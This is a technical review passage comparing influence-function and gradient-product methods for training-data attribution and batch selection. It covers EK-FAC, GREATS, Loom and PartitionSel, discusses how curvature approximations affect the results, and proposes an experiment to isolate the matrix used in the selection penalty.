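After 10 epochs (passes through the data), the Gauss–Newton approximation caused very little of the matrix error but most of the lost accuracy. EK-FAC did slightly better than the exact layer blocks it approximates. So the size of the error in a curvature matrix poorly predicts how much that error harms the scores.

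The early results are also limited because even an exact inverse is badly wrong for a model that has trained for only 10 epochs. This may be one reason that scores were lower at that stage. Hong and colleagues inverted their matrices without damping and discarded directions with curvature below 0.0001. If their learning rate averaged half its peak, ηK was only about 8 after 10 epochs. For a direction with curvature 0.001, the inverse is 1,000, while the later-step formula gives a total effect of less than 8.

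Bae and colleagues tested the effect of training time directly. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into segments, applies the later-step formula to each with an EK-FAC approximation, and combines the results. They compared it with influence functions and TracIn on tasks including tabular regression, image classification and language modelling with GPT-2. On two of the datasets, concrete strength and clothing images, influence functions predicted the results of retraining better than TracIn for models trained close to convergence. TracIn did better for models trained for only three epochs on corrupted versions of the same datasets. SOURCE did best in both cases. The formula predicts this reversal because an example's effect has had little time to fade after three epochs.

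In the same study, Bae and colleagues compared SOURCE with Hydra, a 2021 method that replaces the whole factor for every later step with the identity. They concluded that approximating the Hessian accurately is important for good attribution.

Retraining is a much less useful test when only one example is removed. The correlations dropped sharply for all the methods in that case, because the effect of one example is small compared with the random variation between training runs. Bae and colleagues used up to 100 retraining runs for each subset to reduce this variation.

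### Predicting further training

A person who downloads a finished model can't repeat its training, so Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, propose training it further with and without an example and using the difference in loss as the true score. They averaged these scores over 100 random orderings of the data and used cosine similarity to compare them with the estimates, for 50 or 100 training examples per dataset.

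Gradient products matched the true scores most closely at first, then less closely as further training continued. Influence functions computed with LiSSA or a similar solver mostly held steady or improved, but never matched the scores as closely as gradient products had at their peak. The decline in gradient products fits the later-step formula, in which the identity is exact for one step and gets worse as K grows. By the same formula, the inverse should eventually become the better approximation, so the failure of influence functions to reach that peak is more surprising. The further training may have been too short, or the models too far from the quadratic case.

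The matches were much weaker for an image classifier and for BERT, a language model that Wei and colleagues had fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. On BERT, gradient products were again among the best methods and did better than EK-FAC. When Wei and colleagues retrained tabular regression models from scratch, leaving out one example each time, none of the estimates correlated much with the results.

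Earlier evidence for using curvature came from Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023). In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, they compared EK-FAC and LiSSA with plain gradient products, which they describe as replacing the Gauss–Newton matrix with the identity. They tested small networks and a language model with 810 million parameters. For ground truth, they computed how the finished model responds when one example's weight changes and a penalty keeps the model close to its current outputs and parameters, instead of retraining it. On every task, EK-FAC and LiSSA correlated more strongly with this response than gradient products did.

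As Wei and colleagues point out, that response was designed to resemble what influence functions estimate. The comparison shows that computing an influence function accurately requires curvature, but it is weaker evidence that an accurate influence function predicts the results of retraining. Grosse and colleagues also looked at the training passages that each method ranked highest for the language model. EK-FAC's top passages shared words with the query, while those from gradient products had no noticeable connection to it. This difference is harder to attribute to the choice of measure, although shared words don't prove influence.

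### Removing mislabelled examples

The main defence of using the identity comes from data cleaning. In *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, Yang, Yue and colleagues (2026) study the gradient product at the finished model, which they call Inner Product. They trained image classifiers on five datasets with human labelling errors, removed the 5% of examples that each method scored as most harmful, and retrained. The table gives the average accuracy over the five datasets.

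| Method | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| No removal | 80.90 |
| TracIn, over several checkpoints | 80.07 |
| EK-FAC | 81.26 |
| LiSSA | 82.05 |
| Inner Product | 82.27 |
| Gradient's product with itself | 82.45 |
| Inner Product, averaged over five perturbed models | 82.93 |

Inner Product beat both curvature methods on average and ran more than 100 times faster. But its lead over LiSSA is small and comes entirely from CIFAR-100N; LiSSA averages slightly higher on the other four datasets. The ensemble's lead is larger, but the single-model methods in the table didn't benefit from averaging.

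The product of a gradient with itself did better than Inner Product, although it doesn't use the validation data and so can't be estimating an example's influence on validation loss. As in the earlier TracIn test on wrong labels, gradient length alone is enough to find many mislabelled images, so a method can find them without predicting loss changes accurately.

Wei and colleagues gave 20% of the examples they were scoring the wrong label, then tested how well the true further-training scores identified them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the result was 0.995 for the film reviews but only 0.63 for a dataset on income. A method could therefore estimate the further-training scores perfectly and still miss many of the mislabelled examples in the income data.

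Yang and colleagues argue that the sign of Inner Product reliably shows whether an example helps or harms, even if the exact value is wrong. The first version of their paper, from 2024, explains this geometrically. Multiplying the validation gradient by the inverse Hessian rotates it, and if the rotation is small, Inner Product and influence functions rank most examples in the same order. In a simple convex problem with two-dimensional data, they measured an angle of only 0.66°. In the worked example, where curvature varies by a factor of 100, the angle is about 79°. Examples 1 and 3 still have helpful signs under both methods, but their order reverses. Inner Product is therefore better suited to discarding bad examples than to choosing between good ones.

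There is also some evidence from language models. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on three tasks after removing 5% of the data, which they chose using scores that combined accuracy with fairness across demographic groups. The Inner Product ensemble improved both measures on all three tasks, while LiSSA and EK-FAC each improved one but worsened the other on two tasks. This supports using gradient products for filtering, but the experiment again compared an ensemble with methods that mostly used one model.

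### Damping and other differences between experiments

Yang and colleagues also argue that influence functions already use something close to the identity, because they need damping to make the inverse stable. With a damping constant μ, a direction of curvature λ gets the weight 1/(λ + μ). If μ is much larger than every eigenvalue, all the weights are nearly equal. But practical values of μ are often well below the largest eigenvalues. In the table for 1,000 steps, with damping of 0.1, the flattest direction behaves as it would under the identity, while the steepest direction gets about a hundredth of the flattest direction's weight.

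Two experiments on "influence functions" can therefore test quite different matrices. Grosse and colleagues set μ to a tenth of the mean eigenvalue in each layer. Wei and colleagues used 0.01 for their iterative solvers, after finding that 0.001 matched further training less well, and noted that even larger values might have done better. They trained their image classifier further with a learning rate of 0.04, for which the rule μ = 1/(ηK) gives damping of 25 after one step and about 0.026 after the full ten epochs. Their value of 0.01 was therefore too small throughout, especially at the start, which may explain a good part of the early advantage of gradient products.

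DataInf, an influence method that uses less compute, includes a curvature correction. In tests by Wei and colleagues, however, its scores typically had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with plain gradient products, which suggests that the correction was small. Comparing DataInf with gradient products is therefore weak evidence about the value of curvature.

Some methods divide the product of two gradients by their lengths, which leaves the cosine of the angle between them. Wei and colleagues found that the cosine usually predicted the effect of further training less well than the undivided product. Their derivation suggests this, because an example with a longer gradient moves the model further. The cosine could still help for other purposes, such as finding passages on the same subject as a query, because it reduces the advantage of long gradients. Both measures can be called "gradient similarity",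 but a poor result for one may not apply to the other.

Methods also differ in which parameters they cover. EK-FAC handles linear and convolutional layers, so it leaves out a language model's normalization layers, while gradient products can cover every parameter. Some studies save time by using only the last layer. Grosse and colleagues found that influence in their language models was spread evenly through the network on average, but the middle layers responded to more abstract similarities than the top and bottom ones. If one method uses all layers and another only some, their results may differ for reasons unrelated to the Hessian.

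Distance from convergence is harder to interpret, because it affects both influence functions and Inner Product. The influence function formula assumes that the average training gradient is zero, and Wei and colleagues derive a more general version for models where it is not. If the model is near a minimum, their correction amounts to taking the example's gradient at the parameters that further training would reach. Most implementations omit this correction. Yang and colleagues warn that Inner Product can also fail on under-trained models, because the validation gradient is still changing. In tests by Bae and colleagues, TracIn did well on the models trained for three epochs, but it used a checkpoint from each epoch, while Inner Product uses only the last one.

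### Sampling nearby models instead of inverting the Hessian

Data attribution can avoid computing the Hessian without replacing it with the identity. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu et al., 2025) estimates the effect of the inverse Hessian from a random sample of models near the trained one. The method draws this sample by adding noise to further gradient steps, while a pull of strength γ keeps the parameters close to where they started. It records the loss on every training and validation example at each sampled point. If the losses on a training example and a validation example tend to rise and fall together, giving the training example more weight should lower the validation loss.

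A short calculation shows how this replaces the inverse. If the loss is quadratic around the finished model, the random displacements δ have the covariance matrix (N H_train + γI)⁻¹, so the parameters vary most in flat directions. For small displacements, the two losses change by about g_i·δ and g_val·δ, and the covariance of these changes is

g_valᵀ (N H_train + γI)⁻¹ g_i

This is the damped influence function, including its factor of 1/N when γ is small. If γ is very large, it becomes a multiple of the plain gradient product. Real losses are not quadratic, so the sampled version also reflects higher-order changes that the influence function leaves out.

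They tested the sampling method by retraining an image classifier with about two million parameters on subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. It predicted the retraining results about as well as EK-FAC, and both did better than gradient similarity, which uses the identity in place of the Hessian. On Pythia-14M, a small language model that they fine-tuned, the sampling method did worse than EK-FAC. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling well from language models.

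On the image classifier, EK-FAC was about five times faster than sampling. On the largest Pythia models, sampling was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC, but the job had only 400 training passages and 18 queries, too few to spread out much of EK-FAC's large initial computation. Kreer and colleagues thought retraining those models would take too much compute, so they did not compare accuracy at the scale where sampling is fastest. Another option is to improve the inverse. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) uses EK-FAC to speed up an iterative solver, and *Better Hessians Matter* reports that this gives more accurate attributions than EK-FAC alone.

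### What applies to a single update

The interaction term in the one-step expansion, η² g_iᵀHg_j, contains the validation Hessian, not an inverse Hessian. Replacing it with the identity therefore gives steep directions too little weight relative to flat ones, whereas using the identity in an influence function gives them too much.

The interaction term and influence functions also depend on different parts of the Hessian's spectrum. With the Hessian from the worked example, a gradient of (1, 1) gives 10.1 for both gᵀHg and gᵀH⁻¹g, but the steep direction supplies 99% of the first value and the flat direction supplies 99% of the second. An approximation that is accurate only for the largest eigenvalues could therefore work well in the interaction term and fail in an influence function. The ranking of methods in *Better Hessians Matter* may change for the interaction term, which does not invert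 the Hessian.

Damping is also unnecessary in the expansion, since near-zero eigenvalues contribute little to it. Adding a constant μ to the Hessian's diagonal would add μη² g_i·g_j to every interaction. A developer who uses a curvature estimate from an influence-function library should check whether it already includes damping, because a constant chosen to stabilise an inverse could distort the penalty between examples with large gradients in flat directions.

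Some of the structural findings are more likely to transfer because they describe the curvature matrices themselves. Hong and colleagues found that links between layers made up a larger part of the Gauss–Newton matrix in deeper networks, and that the difference between the Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix was largest early in training. Although they measured this for the training loss on small digit classifiers, the findings are a reason to be cautious about using K-FAC for the interaction term in a deep model's first few epochs.

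The experiments provide almost no evidence about redundancy. An influence function gives two copies of an example the same score, and the LDS predicts a group's effect by adding its members' scores. Neither calculation accounts for one copy making the other less valuable.

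## Whether curvature changes which data are selected

An error in the Hessian harms data selection only if it changes which examples the method picks. An estimate of the gain can be wrong by half and still put the same eight examples at the top of a batch of sixteen. In the pruning test of *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, for instance, the second-order term made no visible difference. The best evidence on replacing the Hessian with the identity would come from training runs that differ only in the matrix used in the overlap penalty. The published runs differ in other ways too, but some of them let us roughly separate the effect of the matrix from those other differences.

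### The original *GREATS* results

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on general instruction data, using five validation examples from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Accuracy on nine of those subjects averaged 54.2% with *GREATS*, 50.4% with ordinary training on the full batches, and 50.8% with picking the examples with the highest loss. On TyDiQA, a question-answering benchmark in 11 languages, Mistral-7B scored 55.0% with *GREATS* and 54.3% with ordinary training. *GREATS* improved the pretraining of GPT-2 small only marginally.

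All 36 subject scores in the published MMLU table are even percentages, which suggests that each subject was tested on 50 questions. If so, the gain over ordinary training is only 17 questions out of 450.

These results can't isolate the effect of the identity approximation. The competing methods choose examples by loss, gradient length, a reference model or text similarity, so none of them uses the validation gradient without the overlap penalty. The paper doesn't label any accuracy run as using the exact Hessian, and the runs presumably used the identity, since the product shortcut depends on it. The whole gain could therefore come from the gradient products.

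Two other findings in the paper suggest the same thing. With only two validation examples, *GREATS* still predicted MMLU test text better than ordinary training did. Wang and colleagues suggest that MMLU's unusual format helps the method find training examples that teach it, which depends on alignment with the validation gradient. The gain also nearly vanished in pretraining, where the validation text came from the same collection as the training text. Pretraining used batches of 16, so the penalty had more chances to affect selection than in the MMLU batches of four. If the gain came mainly from avoiding overlap, pretraining should have benefited at least as much, although a random batch of web text contains little overlap to avoid.

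### How strong the penalty was in each study

Three later studies ran *GREATS* beside other methods, and all used some form of the identity, though its strength varied widely. If a candidate's gradient has the same dot product with each example already chosen as with the validation gradient, each earlier pick lowers the candidate's score by a fraction η of its starting value. The table gives the total reduction at the program's last pick, assuming the code follows the published formulas.

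| Study | Matrix for H | η | Earlier picks | Penalty ÷ starting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, MMLU | I (inferred) | 0.00002 | 1 | 0.00002 |
| Agrawal and colleagues, mathematics | I | 0.00002 | 63 | 0.001 |
| *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* | I in Adam's rescaled coordinates | 0.00015 or 0.0003 | 63 | 0.009 or 0.019 |
| Jiao and Xiong | I | 0.003 | 5,119 | 15.4 |

In the first three studies, the penalty could change a choice only between candidates with almost equal scores. If the squared length of a candidate's gradient is 100 times the product of that gradient with the validation gradient, having already picked an exact copy would lower the candidate's score by only 3% at a learning rate of 0.0003 and 0.2% at 0.00002. The *GREATS* results in these studies are therefore in effect results for gradient products. In the runs by Jiao and Xiong, by contrast, the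 penalty on such a candidate exceeds its starting score after 333 picks.

### Loom and utility-diversity selection

*Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* introduces Loom, a selection method that needs no validation data. Loom scores each candidate by its average gradient product with the other candidates in the batch. It then chooses a weighted subset whose combined gradient should be close to the average gradient over the whole training distribution. The experiments fine-tuned several language models on four tasks, keeping 64 of every 128 candidates.

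They also included UDS, a utility-diversity method that Zou and colleagues proposed in 2025. UDS estimates an example's usefulness from the model's output scores. To estimate diversity, it compares the example's embedding (a vector that summarizes its content) with the embeddings of recently selected examples. It uses neither gradient products nor a Hessian.

To test robustness, the experiments replaced some training responses with responses to other prompts. These are average scores for Llama-3.1-8B over the four tasks:

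| Method | No corruption | 20% corrupted | 40% corrupted | Corrupted share of selected data, at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 54.20 | 51.10 | 47.35 | 20.0% (no selection) |
| *GREATS* | 54.58 | 52.70 | 50.10 | 9.8% |
| UDS | 56.03 | 53.05 | 49.40 | 15.2% |
| Loom | 56.53 | 55.40 | 53.30 | 3.6% |

*GREATS*'s lead over ordinary training grows from 0.4 points on clean data to 2.8 points at 40% corruption. A response to the wrong prompt tends to have a gradient that aligns poorly with those of clean validation examples, so gradient products alone would rank it low. Because the penalty was so weak here, the growing lead is further evidence that gradient products are good at removing bad data, but it provides almost no evidence about the matrix in the penalty.

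UDS beat *GREATS* by about 1.5 points on clean data, so a method can select well without a gradient-based measure of overlap. But UDS replaces both the usefulness score and the overlap penalty, and its lead could come from either change. UDS also keeps a memory of earlier selections, which is absent from the one-step expansion, where the current validation gradient already reflects past updates.

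Loom's own ablations separate the parts better. Loom leads ordinary training by 2.33 points. Choosing the 64 examples with the strongest estimated signal relative to noise, regardless of overlap, lost 0.61 points, so accounting for overlap provides about a quarter of the gain. The spread between random seeds implies an uncertainty of roughly 0.1 points, so the effect is probably real. Replacing Adam's rescaled products with ordinary ones lost 0.82 points, but that change alters the usefulness scores as well as the penalty. Letting each example count towards its own target lost 2.79 points, more than Loom's whole lead.

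A manual check of the 500 MMLU examples that Loom weighted lowest in one run also found more bad data than redundant data. Of these examples, 67% had inconsistent, malformed or wrongly formatted answers, and about 14% were duplicates or near-duplicates of other examples in the batch.

The choice of target also mattered most in a test modelled on the original *GREATS* experiments, with a mixed pool of instructions and small validation sets from the target tasks. For Llama-3.1-8B, *GREATS* averaged 63.3, Loom 63.2 and ordinary training 61.2. *GREATS* gained most on TyDiQA, at 60.4 against 56.3, because the mostly English pool lacked information that the multilingual validation set supplied. Adding the validation gradient to Loom's target raised Loom's average to 64.1.

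### Partition-matroid selection

Agrawal and colleagues' method, PartitionSel, selects training data from several sources and limits how many examples each source may contribute (a partition matroid constraint). It gives each example a non-negative weight and penalizes overlap both within and between sources. The researchers set H = I in both PartitionSel and *GREATS*, so curvature can't explain any difference between the two methods.

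They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems from 14 sources, keeping half of each batch of 128. The table gives average accuracy over all eight benchmarks and over the seven other than the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

| Method | Example weights | Penalizes overlap between sources | All eight, % | Without SAT, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | No | No | 60.1 | 59.3 |
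| *GREATS* | No | Yes | 62.4 | 61.7 |
| *GREATS* within each source | No | No | 62.6 | 61.3 |
| Weighted selection within each source | Yes | No | 62.3 | 61.4 |
| PartitionSel | Yes | Yes | 63.6 | 61.9 |

*GREATS* beat random selection by more than two points with or without the SAT. PartitionSel beat *GREATS* by 1.2 points overall but by only 0.2 without the SAT. Comparing the two weighted methods comes closest to testing the penalty, since only PartitionSel counts overlap between sources. PartitionSel leads that comparison by 1.4 points, or 0.5 without the SAT. This suggests that a wider penalty helps somewhat, but the evidence depends heavily on the SAT.

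Weights also change the problem of the missing constant. With weights w_i and cI in place of H, the predicted gain of a set is

η Σ_i w_i g_i·g_val − ½cη² |Σ_i w_i g_i|²

Dividing every weight by c turns this into 1/c times the same expression with c = 1. So if the weights can take any non-negative values, changing c multiplies the best value of every set by the same factor and does not change their ranking. The penalty has its full effect even at a learning rate of 0.00002, because the best weights grow to compensate. PartitionSel's objective also adds back the self terms, which makes this cancellation slightly inexact. The same cancellation helps Loom, which then rescales its weights to add up to 1 before the update. Both methods avoid the scale problem of *GREATS*, but they still assume equal curvature in every direction of the coordinates they use.

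*GREATS* did not outperform random selection on every task. Agrawal and colleagues also trained a model to generate molecules and scored its output from 0 to 1 by overlap with reference answers. *GREATS* scored 0.61 when it kept an eighth of the batch and 0.62 when it kept a quarter, while random selection scored 0.62. PartitionSel scored 0.63 and 0.66. *GREATS* also did worse than random selection in most of the *OPUS* pretraining runs.

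### Redundant synthetic data

Overlap should matter most for synthetic data, because a language model can rephrase one document many times. Jiao and Xiong studied this case in two experiments.

The first experiment used the groups described earlier, whose average individual scores were nearly equal but whose joint scores varied widely. A 400-million-parameter model was trained on groups of 5,120 passages. Selection by joint score gave an average of 32.0% on eight benchmarks, compared with 31.2% for individual scores and 30.9% for random selection. Nearly all of the lead over individual scores came from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. With groups of 10,240 passages, the lead was 0.5 points and did not come from SQuAD. In a separate reinforcement-learning experiment, selection by joint score led by 1.0 to 1.7 points. The joint scores came from real trial updates and involved no Hessian,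 so these results support modelling interactions but do not favour any particular matrix.

The second experiment compared practical selection methods on pools of equal size that contained 1, 10 or 50 rephrasings of each source document. Each method chose 102,400 passages for further training. GradSim here scores each passage by the cosine between its gradient and the validation gradient. GMRel is a trained model that predicts a passage's usefulness from its text and lowers the prediction if the passage's embedding resembles those of passages already chosen.

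| Method | 1 rephrasing | 10 | 50 | 10, without SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before further training | 29.65 | 29.65 | 29.65 | 32.81 |
| Random selection | 30.38 | 29.58 | 28.10 | 32.91 |
| GradSim | 28.92 | 28.04 | 26.99 | 31.21 |
| *GREATS* | 31.87 | 30.27 | 27.90 | 32.24 |
| GMRel | 31.36 | 30.40 | 27.67 | 31.79 |

With ten rephrasings, *GREATS* and GMRel were the only methods that improved on the starting model. The methods that did not included two more that score passages individually, one by educational quality and the other by shared words. Without SQuAD, however, every method except random selection made the model worse, including *GREATS* and GMRel. With 50 rephrasings, every method made the model worse, and random selection did the least damage. Jiao and Xiong list a single random seed for these runs.

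The comparison of *GREATS* with GradSim is more robust. *GREATS* led by 2.95, 2.23 and 0.91 points in the three pools. Without SQuAD, its leads were 0.44, 1.03 and 1.15 points, growing with the amount of rephrasing, as one would expect from a penalty on overlap. Jiao and Xiong write that the two methods differ only in their selection rule, but in their appendix GradSim uses the cosine between gradients and *GREATS* uses the dot product, so some of the lead may come from the gradients' lengths.

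This is also the only one of these studies in which the identity penalty in *GREATS* was strong. Jiao and Xiong used the full learning rate of 0.003 and summed the gradients of all the data already chosen. Most training software averages gradients, so for one update on the whole group the formula would use 0.003 divided by 5,120. Leaving out that division is equivalent to using cI with c = 5,120. They trained on each group in ten batches of 512, which makes the penalty even harder to interpret as the curvature term of a single update.

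Another of their measurements suggests that this strong penalty did not help by correcting for curvature. They updated the model on each selected group and measured the group's joint effect on validation loss. In the pool with one rephrasing, the groups from *GREATS* were more diverse than those from GradSim but had a slightly smaller joint effect. An accurate second-order term should have made it larger. The better benchmark results therefore probably came from covering more varied material over many training steps. GMRel, which measures overlap without gradients or a Hessian, scored within about half a point of *GREATS* in all three pools. This also suggests that having a strong penalty mattered more than which matrix it used.

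Jiao and Xiong then amplified GMRel's penalty. The model multiplies a passage's predicted usefulness by

1 − (average similarity to earlier picks)/τ

Lowering τ from 1.01 to 0.30 roughly tripled the weight on similarity. In the pool with 50 rephrasings, this improved the average by 4.7%, to about 28.97. That is better than random selection but below the starting model's 29.65, although the paper describes it as surpassing both. The result is some reason to increase c when the data are highly redundant, but it can't be used to set c, because GMRel multiplies scores by a factor that depends on average similarity, while *GREATS* subtracts a sum. Lowering τ may also do more than penalize overlap, because if the average similarity exceeds 0.30, the multiplier turns negative and the most useful passages get the worst scores.

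Jiao and Xiong's diagnostic for finding groups with strong interactions comes closer to testing the replacement of H with the identity. In an appendix, they bound the gap between individual and joint scores by replacing H in ½η² Tr(HC) with its largest curvature times the identity, which leaves only the total spread of the group's gradients. If H were a multiple of the identity and the trial steps were plain gradient steps, ranking groups by spread would rank their gaps almost perfectly. The rank correlations were only about 0.6, but part of the shortfall must arise because the trial steps used AdamW and the diagnostic ignores gradient length.

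Even so, the diagnostic was useful. Measuring the joint effect of only the 20% of groups with the most diverse gradients recovered 75% of the groups in the true top tenth, while measuring a random 20% of groups recovered 20%.

### An experiment that would isolate the matrix

None of these studies runs one selector with different matrices and nothing else changed. Such an experiment would need five versions of the penalty:

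| Matrix in the penalty | What a difference from the row above would measure |
|---|---|
| None | |
| I | The effect of the unscaled identity |
| cI, with c tuned | The effect of the penalty's strength |
| K-FAC or another structured matrix | The effect of unequal curvature |
| Exact H | What the structured matrix misses |

All five versions should use the same candidates and validation examples, start from the same parameters, and treat the self term in the same way. The experimenter should tune c on separate batches. Plain gradient descent is the natural optimizer to start with, because it satisfies the expansion's assumptions. With Adam, all five versions would need the same preconditioner P. The preliminary K-FAC trial for *Filter-then-Weight* was a rough comparison of the third and fourth rows.

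A sixth version should base its penalty on text similarity, scaled to the same average size as the exact Hessian's penalty. If this version matched the exact Hessian, the benefit would come from diversity, and better curvature estimates would be unnecessary.

Much of this can be tested without a long training run. At each of several saved checkpoints, the experimenter could use every version to select eight examples from sixteen and count how many selections match those of the exact Hessian. Two random selections of eight share four examples on average, so only agreement well above four would be informative. A trial update on each set would then measure its true gain. This gain should be measured on both the validation examples and a larger sample from the same task, because a Hessian computed from five examples may fit those five too closely. For a few batches, the experimenter could also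 try all 12,870 possible sets to find the best one. Some batches should contain a known number of copies or rephrasings, since random batches may have too little overlap to distinguish the matrices.

Full training runs would be worthwhile only in settings where the selected sets differ. Based on the earlier count of matrix multiplications, greedy selection with the exact Hessian takes 5.7 times the compute of ordinary training, which is practical for a fine-tuning run of a few hundred steps. If results varied as little between seeds as Loom's did, four seeds per version could detect a difference of about 0.3 points. Accounting for overlap improved Loom's results by only 0.61 points in total, so the effect of changing the matrix could easily be too small to detect with four seeds.
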